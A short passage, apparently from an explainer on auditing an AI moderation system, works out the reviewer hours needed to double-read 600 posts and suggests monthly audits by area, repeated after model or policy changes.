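Reading 600 posts twice, at five minutes per reading, takes 100 hours. The earlier team of five reviewers, who together have 25 productive hours a day, would need four days for each area. A platform of that size might audit one area a month, starting where users complain most, and repeat an area's audit after any change to the model or to its policy.
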